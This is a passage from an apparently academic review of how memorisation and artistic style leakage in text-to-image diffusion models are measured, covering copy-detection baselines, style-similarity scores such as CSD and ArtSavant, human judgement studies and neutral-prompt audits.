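Exact copies have become rarer as developers have removed duplicates from training data. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) describes near-duplicates as "rare and difficult to elicit from modern models". A looser kind of copying persists, in which a model reproduces most of a training picture but varies some part of it. Webster (2023) named this the template verbatim in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* and found examples in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), which tests ways of reducing memorisation, studies only templates in Stable Diffusion 2.0, because exact copies are much rarer in models trained on de-duplicated data.

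Majhi and Bagchi show how much the results depend on the kind of copying one looks for. They tested 61 pictures that earlier work had identified as memorised by Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts known to trigger them. Only 39 of 1,826 outputs were pixel-level copies, and those came from just five pictures. Most of the copying was of layout. They also measured similarity with SSCD and compared the results with those for ordinary captions, using a procedure that keeps the expected share of false positives to 5%. This test classed 36 of the 61 pictures as memorised. Adding four random tokens to each prompt cut the number to 11, though the model's weights hadn't changed.

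The first test on Stable Diffusion 2 checked whether each prompt reproduced the picture originally paired with it, and none did. A second test checked for a layout shared by many pictures, and 189 of 197 prompts tested positive. An auditor looking for copies of *The Starry Night* could miss them in the same way by comparing outputs with one museum photograph and ignoring posters of the painting.

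Most of these searches start from a caption, but copies can emerge without one. In *SIDE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recovered training pictures from models that take no prompts, which many researchers had assumed to be safe. They also generated 512,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 without text prompts. About 0.13% of these (roughly 670) closely matched pictures already known to be memorised, but the matches came from only about 30 different training pictures. Their method requires access to the model's weights, so it reveals what the model stores rather than what an ordinary user would see.

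In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) recovered logos, product photographs and furnished rooms from Stable Diffusion 1.4 without using captions or training data. The room images came from online shops that paste different artworks onto the same wall. In the recovered images, the furniture stayed fixed while the pictures on the wall kept changing, so in this case the model had memorised the setting better than the art.

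### How likely was the match anyway?

A match is weak evidence of memorisation if the output was likely without it. Nasr and colleagues ran into this problem with CIFAR-10. When they accepted any output within a distance of 0.05 of a training picture, nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes, which resemble each other whether or not anyone copied them. They therefore divided the distance by the output's average distance to its 50 nearest training pictures:

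$$\ell(\hat{x}, x) = \frac{\ell_2(\hat{x}, x)}{\alpha \cdot \mathbb{E}_{y \in S}\,[\ell_2(\hat{x}, y)]}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the output, $x$ is the training picture, $S$ contains the 50 neighbours, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. An output at a distance of 0.06 from one training picture of a sky and about 0.06 from fifty others scores about 2. An output at a distance of 0.07 from one picture of a car and 0.2 from the other neighbours scores 0.7. The lower score is much stronger evidence of copying, even though the raw distance is larger. The measure identified 1,280 memorised pictures among about a million outputs from 16 models.

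*Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) tested 10,000 outputs from each of its CIFAR-10 models for copies and found none, but the same test flagged 19 of 10,000 real photographs that were not in the training set. A reported copy rate of 0.2% could therefore mean only that the image collection contains near-duplicates. Finding no copies in 10,000 outputs only rules out rates above about 3 in 10,000.

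Checking whether an output resembles the picture that went with its caption more than it resembles random training pictures can make unmemorised pictures seem memorised. The caption describes the picture, so an output for "a village at night" will look more like the original village than like a photograph of a shoe, even if the model has not memorised the village. Majhi and Bagchi ran this test on 2,365 pictures that they had chosen as unmemorised controls, and 596 came out as memorised. The fair comparison is with how closely outputs for other captions resemble their own originals.

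For language models, Tiwari and colleagues build the baseline into the definition. A model has memorised the continuation $s$ of a training text $p$ only if

$$P(s \mid p) > m \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n$$

The first condition requires that the model be reasonably likely to produce $s$ after $p$. The second requires that $s$ be much more likely after $p$ than after other texts, where $P(s)$ is estimated by averaging over 5,000 random openings from the training data. The ratio of these two probabilities was only 2.9 for a passage ending in "Saginaw Bay", but 3,358 for one ending in "Autonomie Club". Even in a test set where every sequence occurs just once in the training data, about 40% of the sequences that the model could reproduce were common phrasing. The threshold $n$ has to be set separately for each model and doesn't guarantee any particular error rate.

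For a pictorial motif, such as a crescent moon beside a steeple, the matching baseline would be how often it appears in night villages by other artists, preferably in pictures the model never trained on. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues have a formula that one can adapt for this:

$$\lambda = \frac{P_{\text{model}} - P_{\text{fair}}}{1 - P_{\text{fair}}}$$

$P_{\text{model}}$ is how often the motif appears in the outputs, and $P_{\text{fair}}$ is the baseline. If the motif appears in 60% of outputs and in 50% of other artists' night villages, $\lambda$ is 0.2. If it appears in only 5% of other artists' night villages, $\lambda$ rises to 0.58. The formula counts all the excess as copying, although a model may overproduce common motifs, and it doesn't identify whose picture the motif came from.

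To detect style leakage, an auditor needs a baseline from other artists' pictures or from a model trained without Van Gogh's. The language metric takes its baseline from the model's own outputs, which would hide a style that had leaked into all of them. If Van Gogh's swirls appeared in everything the model makes, they would be as common under random prompts as under "a village at night". The ratio would be close to 1, and the auditor would dismiss the leak as a common feature.

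### From copying to style

A low copy rate is no evidence against style leakage, because these tests cover only near-copies of training images. A model could put Van Gogh's swirls into every sky and still pass all of them if its compositions didn't match any training picture. Somepalli and colleagues left style out of their definition of replication because they considered it too subjective, and Majhi and Bagchi acknowledge that a test restricted to near-duplicates can't detect looser resemblance.

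There is some evidence that a model can reproduce an artist's style without closely copying a painting. In the 2022 study, Somepalli and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for known paintings by about 20 artists, giving the title and artist of each. The results ranged from close reproductions to loose variations, and the style was still recognisable in the loose ones. Because the prompts named the artists, this was imitation on request rather than style leakage.

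A viewer can mistake a memorised picture for a learned style. Somepalli and colleagues started with a prompt for Hokusai's *Great Wave off Kanagawa* and removed words until only "painting" and "wave" were left. The outputs still had a wave shaped like the one in the original. Someone who saw only the last prompt and its output might conclude that Hokusai's style had leaked into the model's seascapes, when the model may have been repeating one famous picture.

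Tests for near-copies can miss the influence of a single painting, because a model can learn the painting without storing an exact copy. When Sharma and Martiniani prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the Mona Lisa, the result was recognisable but kept changing and never became an exact reproduction. Such an image can differ too much from the original to count as a copy but still be close enough to get a high style score.

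A prompt such as "a car park at noon" also helps distinguish a learned style from a memorised painting. Hokusai's line and colour could appear in the car park if the model has learned how he drew, but if it has learned only the *Great Wave*, they should mostly disappear from a picture without a wave.

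## Scores of stylistic likeness

To detect an artist's style in a picture that doesn't copy a particular work, researchers need a score that stays high when the subject and composition change. They usually train a network to give similar embeddings to pictures by the same artist, then compare a generated picture's embedding with those of the artist's real works. Such a score could serve as $s_W$ in the definition of leakage.

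### The Contrastive Style Descriptor

*Investigating Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD), which many later papers use to score imitations. The paper defines style as the overall characteristics of an image that people identify with an artist or movement, such as colour, brushwork, composition and perspective. This definition let the researchers take their labels from captions.

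They started with 12 million LAION pictures that had high predicted aesthetic scores, and searched the captions for 5,600 tags naming artists, movements and media. After discarding tags that matched more than 100,000 captions, such as "photograph", and merging near-duplicates, they were left with 511,921 pictures and 3,840 tags. The tags are rough, because a fan's homage with "Van Gogh" in its caption counts the same as a real Van Gogh.

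They then fine-tuned CLIP's image network with two objectives. One pulls together the embeddings of pictures that share at least one tag. For two such pictures, $i$ and $j$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{ij} = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is their cosine similarity, $k$ runs over the other pictures in the same training batch, and $\tau$ is 0.1. Suppose picture $i$ has a similarity of 0.6 to $j$ and 0.4 to the only other picture in the batch. The fraction is then 0.88, and training pushes it towards 1 by moving $i$ closer to $j$ and away from the other picture.

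The other objective needs no tags. The network receives two altered versions of one picture and learns to give them similar embeddings. Most such systems change the colours or add blur, which teaches the network to ignore style. Somepalli and colleagues instead flipped, rotated and resized the pictures, which changes the layout but leaves the colours and brushwork nearly intact. These alterations also keep the subject, so the network probably learns to ignore subjects mainly from tags that cover many different subjects.

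Researchers scored a generated picture against an artist by measuring how similar its embedding is to the average embedding of the artist's paintings. After inspecting pictures generated in the styles of 96 artists, they suggested that a score below 0.5 indicates that the style is absent and that a score above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present. They did not validate this hypothesis.

They did validate retrieval. On WikiArt, with 1,119 artists, the closest match to a painting was by the same artist 64.6% of the time, compared with 59.4% for unmodified CLIP and about 0.09% by chance. Most errors were between artists of the same movement. For example, the network matched paintings by Monet with ones by his fellow Impressionists Gustave Loiseau and Alfred Sisley, and paintings by Picasso with ones by Braque.

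CSD does less well on art unlike its training data. *StyleDecoupler* (Jia, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) tested it on a new collection of 280,000 artworks with better coverage of non-Western art. For Chinese art, CSD's closest match was correct 37.8% of the time, compared with 52.5% for unmodified CLIP. CLIP also beat CSD on the collection as a whole. Jia, Zhang and Zhou were promoting a rival method, but they had no such stake in CLIP.

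### Early results for Stable Diffusion

Somepalli and colleagues applied CSD mainly to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, both released in 2022, so their findings describe an early generation of image models. Version 2.1 imitated some artists, such as Georges Seurat and Leonid Afremov, much better than others. Its imitations of the fantasy artists Greg Rutkowski and Ruan Jia scored low and looked little like their work, although version 1.4 had imitated both styles well.

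After finishing the study, the researchers learned of a report that version 2.1's training data had left out Rutkowski's work. They suspect that the developers also excluded or later removed five other artists, including Ruan Jia. Comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of removing an artist's work, because they also use different text encoders, the networks that interpret the prompt. Version 2.1 may still be able to paint like Rutkowski but no longer respond to his name, and testing it with prompts that name artists can't rule this out.

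The subject of the picture also made a large difference. The researchers asked version 2.1 for "a painting in the style of" each of 400 artists, and the closest match among the tagged pictures carried the right artist's tag 24.5% of the time. This fell to 10.8% when the prompt also specified a woman, 6.4% for a house and 4.9% for a dog. The model may imitate artists less well when the prompt keeps it from using one of their usual subjects, or CSD scores may depend partly on the subject. Across the 96 artists, however, scores with and without a specified subject were highly correlated, so the ranking of artists was fairly stable.

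In a smaller test with a later model, SDXL Turbo, prompts named two artists. The artist with the higher CSD score usually dominated the result. The researchers suspect this reflects how common each style was in the training data, but they didn't count the training pictures to check. The paper's conclusion associates copying with complex prompts, which contradicts its own analysis, where visible style copying occurred mostly with short ones.

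### The discrimination gap

A high CSD score should be evidence for one artist in particular. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, tested a condition that must hold for this to be true, which is that an artist's real works resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's. Let $A_k$ be the set of works by artist $k$. The typical similarity between artists $k$ and $j$ is

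$$\mu_{kj} = \operatorname{median}\{\cos(x,y) : x \in A_k,\; y \in A_j,\; x \neq y\}$$

and the discrimination gap of artist $k$ is

$$g_k = \mu_{kk} - \max_{j \neq k} \mu_{kj}$$

The gap is the median similarity among an artist's own works minus their median similarity to the works of the most similar other artist. Isaac Levitan and Ivan Shishkin, for example, were both Russian landscape painters. Levitan's works have a median similarity of 0.289 to one another and 0.319 to Shishkin's. His gap is therefore −0.030, and a picture with a high Levitan score may well be closer to Shishkin's work.

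The figures for Levitan also cast doubt on giving scores of 0.5 and 0.8 fixed meanings. Given an internal similarity of 0.289 and about 20 works, a genuine Levitan would typically score only about 0.5 against the average of the others, even after rescaling that average to unit length. Yet a score of 0.5 supposedly indicates that his style is absent.

Frochte assembled Commons-89, a collection of 1,645 public-domain works by 89 artists, and had a person inspect every image. The gap was negative for 20 of the artists and positive but below 0.05 for another 18. Two larger public collections also had many failures.

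| Collection | Artists with a negative gap | Share | Share with 89 artists and ten works each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons-89 | 20 of 89 | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| WikiArt | 19 of 128 | 14.8% | 27.5% |
| ArtBench-10 | 646 of 1,639 | 39.4% | 19.4% |

ArtBench-10 looks worst in the third column mainly because it has the most artists. The formula uses the closest rival, so adding artists makes failure more likely. Small sets of works also make failures more common because their medians are noisier. In the last column, where the numbers of artists and works are fixed, about a fifth to a quarter of artists fail in each of the three collections. Among the published evaluations Frochte reviewed that gave a number, the largest reference set was also ten works.

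The overall rate is more reliable than the list of names. When Frochte resampled the works, the 95% interval for the gap lay entirely below zero for only three of the 20 artists. Replacing the median with other statistics gave between 13 and 31 failures and changed a third to nearly half of the names on the list.

### Why the gap turns negative

Frochte identifies three causes. One is that some artists' works are so tightly clustered that they have high similarity to nearly everything nearby. Goya's works in Commons-89, all etchings, have a median similarity of 0.745 to each other, and Goya is the closest rival of seven other artists. A method called cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) corrects for such crowding:

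$$s_{\text{CSLS}}(x, A) = \big(s(x, A) - r(x)\big) + \big(s(x, A) - \bar r_A\big)$$

Here $s(x, A)$ is the average similarity between picture $x$ and the artist's works $A$, $r$ is a picture's average similarity to its 15 nearest neighbours in the whole collection, and $\bar r_A$ is the average of $r$ over the artist's works. Suppose a picture with an $r$ of 0.5 has an average similarity of 0.50 to a crowded set of works and 0.45 to a scattered one. If $r$ averages 0.75 in the crowded set and 0.5 in the scattered one, the corrected scores are −0.25 and −0.10, so the scattered set now ranks higher.

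This correction needs no retraining. Frochte scored each picture against an artist's whole set of works, which is closer to how researchers use CSD. In this test, the correction reduced the number of artists with negative gaps from 12 of 89 to four. On WikiArt the number fell from ten to three, and on ArtBench-10 from 479 to 298. But the corrected scores depend on the reference collection, so scores from different collections aren't comparable.

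Technique is another cause. Gustave Doré made paintings, drawings and prints, and CSD places these far apart. Two works by the same artist had an average similarity of 0.496 when made with the same technique and 0.366 when made with different ones. Among 67 artists with at least ten paintings, 15 had negative gaps when Frochte used all their works and nine when he used only their paintings.

Matching the subject had the opposite effect. When Frochte restricted WikiArt to portraits, the number of negative gaps rose from ten to 17 among the 99 artists with enough portraits. CSD evidently distinguishes artists partly by what they paint. That helps with identifying artists, but it is a problem for measuring leakage, where a picture of a car park in Van Gogh's style has to count as a match to Van Gogh.

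No correction removed the similarity that comes from a shared tradition, as with Levitan and Shishkin. It persisted in all four networks that Frochte tested, including three trained without style labels. He suggests that CSD's training objective makes it worse. Two Russian landscapes in oil may share a tag for their movement or medium, and one shared tag is enough for training to move their embeddings closer together.

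### The gap on generated pictures

Frochte then checked whether the gap predicts how CSD scores generated pictures. He chose four artists with large positive gaps and four with negative ones, and took six works by each. For each work, he prompted four recent models, Seedream 5.5, FLUX 3, Kling 3 Omni and Nano Banana 2, with the artist's name, the technique and a description of the motif. He compared each generated picture with all 89 sets of works.

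The intended artist ranked first for 88 of 95 generated pictures among artists with positive gaps, but for only one of 92 among those with negative gaps. Results for real works were almost the same: the true artist ranked first for 23 of 24 in the positive group and two of 24 in the negative group, so the difference should not be attributed to the image models. Of the 24 pictures generated in Levitan's style, 19 ranked closest to Shishkin. The correction raised the negative group's total only from one to three.

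Additional training didn't solve the problem either. Frochte fine-tuned an older model, FLUX.1-dev, on works by Levitan, and only nine of 60 pictures were closer to Levitan's works than to Shishkin's. With the correction, the number rose to 18. The same procedure worked far better for the Japanese painter Kawanabe Kyōsai, whose total against a rival rose from two to 44 of 60. These tests on a few artists show that the problem can survive fine-tuning, but not how often it does.

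Another of Frochte's results is relevant to an auditor looking for Van Gogh's style in the village picture. Frochte gave unmodified FLUX.1-dev the names of 15 artists along with neutral subjects. Van Gogh's works ranked first for fewer than 3% of the pictures whose prompts named him. Either the model responded weakly to his name or CSD failed to pick up the style, and the score alone doesn't show which.

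CSD still has uses despite the gap. If two models get the same prompts and are scored against the same reference works, a difference between their scores is real, and the definition of leakage requires this comparison. But a drop in the score is ambiguous. If Levitan's score fell after an experimenter removed his paintings from the training set, the model might have lost his loose handling of paint or just become worse at Russian forests.

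### ArtSavant

CSD compares individual pictures, but an artist's style is a property of a whole body of work. Moayeri, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) therefore treat style as a classification problem in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They argue that an artist must have a unique style if a classifier consistently recognises their work among that of hundreds of others. If the classifier also assigns generated pictures to that artist, the generative model may be copying the style.

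The tool ArtSavant contains about 91,000 works by 372 artists, each with at least 100 works on WikiArt. Its main component, DeepMatch, is a small classifier that takes CLIP embeddings and picks one of the 372 artists for each picture. It then takes a majority vote over a set of pictures, naming an artist only if it picked that artist for at least half of them. On works held out of training, DeepMatch picked the right artist for 72.8% of individual pictures and recognised 89.3% of the artists by majority vote.

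A judge can't inspect a classifier's reasons, so the tool also has a more transparent component, TagMatch. It uses CLIP to label each picture with terms from a vocabulary of 260, covering features such as colours, shapes, brushwork and subject. Combinations of terms can be distinctive even though single terms aren't. About 40% of the artists often use simple colours, but only about 15% often combine them with an Impressionist style. TagMatch lengthens the combinations until few or no other artists share them, then looks for the same combinations in the generated pictures. It named the right artist 61.6% of the time. In a check of 1,000 labels, a majority of three human raters rejected 17%, and all three gave the same answer for only 51%.

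The two components follow the test for substantial similarity in US copyright law, which considers both the specific elements that two works share and their overall impression. Moayeri and colleagues draw on Sobel's argument that expressive choices that aren't protected individually may be protectable in combination. They also point out that courts have protected characters who develop over several works, such as James Bond. They argue that an artist who wanted legal protection for a style would first have to show that the style is distinctive, and that this can be measured. They don't argue that the law should grant such protection.

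To estimate the risk of copying, one study prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and OpenJourney with the titles of real paintings and the artists' names. On average across the three models, DeepMatch recognised 20.2% of the 372 artists in the generated pictures, and the study describes these artists as at risk. For sixteen artists, including Van Gogh, Monet and the living painter Jacek Yerka, DeepMatch recognised the artist in over 75% of the generated pictures.

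With prompts like "a bottle in forest in the style of Jeff Koons", the share at risk fell to 8%. Titles probably raise the share because they steer the model towards the artist's usual subjects, and sometimes towards a particular painting. The classifier may also depend on those subjects. DeepMatch recognised 88% of Canaletto's real works, but he painted Venice so often that a classifier could recognise his work by detecting canals. All of these prompts name the artist, so even the 8% figure covers only imitation that the prompt asked for.

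Moayeri and colleagues also tested whether a model copies an artist more closely than other artists already do. For each artist, they removed the most similar rival from the classifier's list, retrained the classifier, and had it label the rival's real works. It assigned at least half of those works to the artist in only three cases. Whenever DeepMatch flagged a model's pictures as a match, they matched more strongly than the rival's works did. This comparison is better evidence than a raw score because it shows how much likeness is normal between human artists. It still depends on who is in the collection. If only one of the 372 artists works in a certain tradition, the classifier may assign any picture in that tradition to that artist.

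### Recognising the artist instead of the style

A classifier that recognises individual artists can give a misleadingly good result when an auditor wants to know whether a whole movement has leaked. Ashton (2026) measured this in *Style or Signature?* with ten paintings by each of eight artists in each of four movements (320 in total). Assigning each painting to the most common movement among its five nearest neighbours in CLIP's embeddings gave an accuracy of 0.869.

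In this test, a new Dalí painting could count as Surrealist just because its neighbours were other Dalí paintings. Ashton therefore repeated the test with an artist-disjoint rule, which excluded neighbours by the same artist. Accuracy fell to 0.766, and the drop was very uneven.

| Movement | Any neighbours allowed | Neighbours by the same artist excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Impressionism | 0.938 | 0.900 |
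| Cubism | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| Abstract Expressionism | 0.975 | 0.850 |
| Surrealism | 0.713 | 0.513 |

Impressionist paintings share a look that doesn't depend on any one painter. Surrealist paintings share ideas more than a look, and two painters, Joan Miró and André Masson, account for much of the movement's low score. Surrealism also scored lowest with three other networks. One of them was trained only on images, so the way people write about Surrealism can't fully explain the low score.

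The experiment was small and did not match the movements for subject matter. Excluding an artist also leaves fewer correct neighbours to find, which alone would lower accuracy slightly. Ashton did not test CSD, but CSD's training tags include artists' names, so it probably has the same problem. An auditor who wants to show that Surrealism itself has leaked should use a score that still works for Surrealists with no pictures in the reference set.

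### Human judgements

People's judgements may be a poor standard for these scores, because people find the task hard too. Somepalli and colleagues showed 30 untrained volunteers a picture and asked which of four others was by the same artist. The volunteers did worse than CSD and most of the other networks, and beat only SSCD, the copy detector. However, the test counted only a picture by the same artist as correct, and a person may see a shared style in two pictures by different painters.

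Other surveys test whether people can tell AI pictures from human work. Asperti, George and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles*, assembled 953 imitations of historical painting styles from 12 models. About 600 people, mostly students and colleagues, saw a mixture of these and real paintings and had to say which were human work. They mistook the AI pictures for human work 29% of the time, but they also mistook about 20% of the real paintings for AI, so a good part of the 29% may be guessing.

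This measures how authentic a picture seems, not whose style it has. Asperti and colleagues point out that a convincing Cubist picture would score well even if the prompt had asked for a Renaissance one. The ranking of the models changed considerably in their separate survey on how well the pictures followed their prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was among the six most convincing models but not among the six that followed their prompts best.

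Artists are probably the best judges of whether an imitation has their style. For *The Art That Poses Back*, twelve contemporary artists each supplied three works, and ChatGPT made two imitations of each. The artists graded how far they recognised their own visual language on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average was 3.58. *Back to Back with a Copy* (Dinu, Mihail and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with Google's Gemini, and the average rose to 4.99. Grades varied widely between artists in both studies, and the sample was narrow, with twelve people mostly from the same gallery.

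The artists commented on qualities that the scores may not measure. Tom Chamberlain, who builds up drawings by erasing and redrawing marks, wanted "more hand, more touch" in the imitations. Philip Patkowitsch thought that Gemini presented his works better than he did, but only because it had reused parts of the originals. That reuse would probably raise a style score.

The comparison with embeddings is weaker than the papers suggest. *The Art That Poses Back* converts the artists' average grade into a distance, 1 − 0.358 = 0.642, and treats its closeness to the 0.648 measured by the VGG19 network as a sign of agreement. For Gemini, the same conversion gives 0.501, while VGG19's average distance rose from 0.674 to 0.699. The artists saw more of their style in the new imitations but VGG19 measured less likeness, so the earlier agreement was probably a coincidence. CLIP's distance, however,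 fell by 15%, in line with the artists' grades. Both studies also treat large differences in composition as a shortcoming, although the prompt explicitly asked for a different one.

Jia and colleagues make a more direct comparison. Five experts rated 4,800 generated pictures. The StyleDecoupler score had an average error of 0.91 relative to their ratings, compared with 1.10 for a standard CLIP score. The paper doesn't state the rating scale, so it is hard to say how good 0.91 is.

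### From likeness to cause

With suitable reference works, a style score can show that a likeness recurs across many prompts and is stronger than the likeness between the artist and others with similar styles. It can also help narrow down which works to remove from the training data in an experiment. If the score is reliably high for an artist's real works but not for a model's pictures, that is some evidence that the model isn't visibly reproducing the style.

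A style score is calculated from pictures alone. If a model trained on Van Gogh and a model trained without him produced identical pictures of a village, both pictures would get the same score. The score therefore can't show which model made a picture, however well the score captures his brushwork. Better embeddings would reduce false matches, such as the one between Thomas Jones and a picture that hardly changed without his work, but they would not remove this limit.

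Frochte's etchings show that a likeness can easily mislead. He repeated the Goya prompts without Goya's name, keeping only the technique and the motif, and Goya's works still ranked first for all 18 pictures. Few other artists in the collection are represented mainly by prints, so a model that had learned etching from other printmakers might well get the same result, which an auditor could mistake for style leakage. For Frans Hals, who painted in oil like most of the other artists, leaving out the name reduced the first-place matches to ten of 18.

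Even a likeness that everyone accepts may come from somewhere other than the training data. In the two studies with living artists, the researchers uploaded the original works with the prompt, so the models could imitate them without having trained on them. One of ChatGPT's imitations of Patkowitsch contained a version of a painting by another participant, Ion Grigorescu. ChatGPT had already imitated other artists' works by then, so the painting may have carried over from earlier in the session.

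ChatGPT and Gemini both turned Ciprian Mureșan's ironic picture of communist youth into similar images of patriotic drummers. Dinu and colleagues take this likeness as a sign that the models trained on the same visual data. That is possible, but the likeness could also come from the picture and instructions, which were the same for both models.

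## Tests for a style the prompt did not ask for

The most direct way to test a finished model for style leakage is to give it prompts that don't mention style and score how closely its pictures resemble the work of particular artists. *The Silent Brush*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, does this with a three-stage protocol called Art Arena.

### The three stages of Art Arena

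In the Entry Trials, the prompt names the style (for example, "a village at night in the style of Van Gogh") and the researcher checks whether the model reproduces it. A model that succeeds must have learned from its training data to connect the artist's name with a visual style, though perhaps as much from homages and posters as from the paintings.

A failed Entry Trial is harder to interpret because the model may be able to produce an artist's style without linking it to the artist's name, as with Greg Rutkowski and Stable Diffusion 2.1. In *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) tried artists' names on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. The names often had little or no effect, even in short prompts, and most of the pictures were photorealistic with or without them. The researchers suspect that the developers filtered the training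 data, but note that a user might still get the style by describing it.

The Motif Duels combine styles in controlled prompts to see how they blend and which one dominates. A prompt might ask for a harbour in the styles of both Van Gogh and Hokusai. The order of the names could matter. Su and colleagues added up to three artists' names to the same prompt in SDXL, a 2023 successor to the early Stable Diffusion models, keeping the starting noise fixed. With short prompts, the average CLIP similarity was 0.57 between pictures with no name and one name, 0.71 between one and two names, and 0.78 between two and three. Each new name changed the picture less than the one before, so a fair duel should use both orders.

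Raw style scores can also pick the wrong winner, because some artists score higher than others on almost any picture. One remedy is to measure how far the blend has moved towards each artist:

$$r_A = \frac{s_A(AB) - s_A(\varnothing)}{s_A(A) - s_A(\varnothing)}$$

$s_A$ is the score for artist $A$, and the brackets show whether the prompt names both artists, neither ($\varnothing$) or only $A$. Suppose both artists score 0.5 in the blend and 0.6 when named alone, but Van Gogh scores 0.2 and Hokusai 0.4 when the prompt names neither. Van Gogh's $r$ is 0.75 and Hokusai's is 0.5, so Van Gogh dominates even though their scores in the blend are equal. Winning a duel shows that naming the artist strongly increases the presence of that style, but it doesn't show that the style appears when the prompt leaves the name out.

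To test for unrequested styles, the Influence Ledger leaves style out of the prompt and ranks styles by how likely they are to reappear. *The Silent Brush* is named after this unprompted reappearance of styles. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) gives good reason to think it can happen, since it found that logos repeated in training data return in outputs whose prompts don't mention them.

### What the Influence Ledger measures

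Art Arena doesn't remove any training data, so the Influence Ledger can estimate the presence of a style, $F_W(\theta)$, but not its leakage, $L(W)$. Estimating leakage requires a second model trained without the works.

A style's presence can differ greatly from its leakage, which is the drop in presence when the model is trained without the artist's works. Suppose Van Gogh's style has a presence of 0.30 in the full model and 0.10 in a model trained without his works, while a conventional landscape painter's style goes from 0.40 to 0.39. The landscape painter would rank higher by presence, but Van Gogh's leakage would be 20 times as large (0.20 versus 0.01).

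The Entry Trials do not fill this gap. Even if they show that the model learned Van Gogh's look from its training data, and the ledger shows that look in neutral pictures, the look in those pictures may not come from his works. For example, a model could have learned to associate Levitan's name with his style and still have learned to paint Russian forests mainly from Shishkin.

A consistent result in the ledger makes chance an unlikely explanation and rules out imitation on request. The result could still come from general capability, the influence of similar artists, or the model's default look, which is how it renders things when the prompt doesn't specify a style. Default looks differ enough between image generators that image networks can often distinguish their outputs.

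A model's default look may come from many sources, including developers' preference for training pictures with high aesthetic scores. If the look resembles one artist's work, that artist will rank high whatever the subject of the prompt. The resemblance might be a coincidence, or the look might have come from that artist's pictures, which would be leakage on a very large scale. A neutral-prompt test alone can't distinguish these cases.

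### The same prompts with different names

Su and colleagues ask whether a classifier can tell from a generated picture which artist the prompt named. Their dataset has 1.95 million generated pictures and covers 110 artists whom Stable Diffusion users often name.

The researchers wrote 500 short prompts of the form "A picture of … in the style of …" and adapted 1,000 longer ones from the prompts of real users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator. One long prompt is for a picture of the zodiac sign Pisces as a cat, in an artist's style but also as a "realistic 3d render". The researchers put different artists' names into the same prompts, so a classifier can't identify an artist from the subject the user chose. The Midjourney pictures are an exception because they came from an existing collection, where users may have paired artists with their usual subjects.

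The table gives the accuracy for the 100 artists whose generated pictures were available for training. CSD finds the most similar picture in a reference set of generated images with known artist names. The trained classifier is a CLIP network fine-tuned on generated pictures to choose among the artists' names.

| Generator | CSD, short prompts | Trained classifier, short prompts | CSD, long prompts | Trained classifier, long prompts |
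|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 61.3% | 65.2% | 32.1% | 40.2% |
| SDXL | 66.4% | 76.4% | 30.1% | 40.7% |
| PixArt-Σ | 38.0% | 41.9% | 9.4% | 12.9% |
| Midjourney | not tested | not tested | 34.4% | 57.6% |

Random guessing would be right 1% of the time, or 2.9% for Midjourney, where the test covered only 34 artists. The classifiers therefore recover a lot of information about the artist's name, but their accuracy depends heavily on the prompt and the generator.

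PixArt-Σ, an open model from 2024, is the hardest case partly because adding an artist's name to the prompt changes its pictures less. With short prompts, its pictures with and without a name had an average similarity of 0.63, compared with 0.57 for SDXL and 0.52 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its pictures from prompts with a name were also less similar to the artists' real works.

Long prompts weaken the effect of a name in all three models. For SDXL, the similarity between pictures with and without a name rose from 0.57 to 0.74 with long prompts. The other words in a long prompt also help determine the style, which reduces the name's effect and probably weakens the default look too. If so, the Influence Ledger's results will depend on how fully its prompts specify the style, and leakage will be easiest to see with short prompts.

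The generators also have their own versions of each artist's style. When CSD searched real artworks instead of generated pictures, its accuracy on SDXL's short prompts fell from 66.4% to 31.9%. The set of real works was much smaller, about 10,000 pictures, which may explain some of the drop. But a prototypical network, which learns to place each picture near the average embedding of the right artist's real works, also did worse with real art. It averaged 16.5% on SDXL when trained on real art, compared with 43.9% when trained on generated pictures.

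An auditor who compares neutral outputs only with Van Gogh's paintings might therefore miss a leaked style that the model renders in its own way. It would help to use references that the model generated from prompts containing his name. But if a model does not respond to an artist's name, its pictures will look almost the same with or without the name in the prompt, and a ledger based on those references would rank the artist near the top because the name had no effect.

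References from a different generator may not help either. Su and colleagues added training pictures from one generator after another, and accuracy on a generator improved only once they included that generator's own pictures. A classifier calibrated on SDXL therefore can't safely be used to audit a newer model.

### Telling a requested style from a default look

In a separate experiment, Su and colleagues tested whether a classifier could detect whether a prompt had named an artist. Half of the SDXL pictures they used were made from prompts without an artist's name, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A simple classifier using CSD embeddings was right 92.5% of the time for short prompts and 70.2% for long ones.

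The result for long prompts would be less useful in practice than it sounds, because most prompts don't name an artist. In a sample of 10,000 Midjourney prompts, 25.5% named at least one. If a detector is right 70% of the time whether or not the prompt named an artist, it will correctly flag about 18 of every 100 pictures and falsely flag about 22, so more than half of its flags will be wrong. The true share could be higher, since the training set had 100 times as many pictures from prompts that named an artist as from prompts that didn't, which may have biased the classifiers towards predicting that an artist was named.

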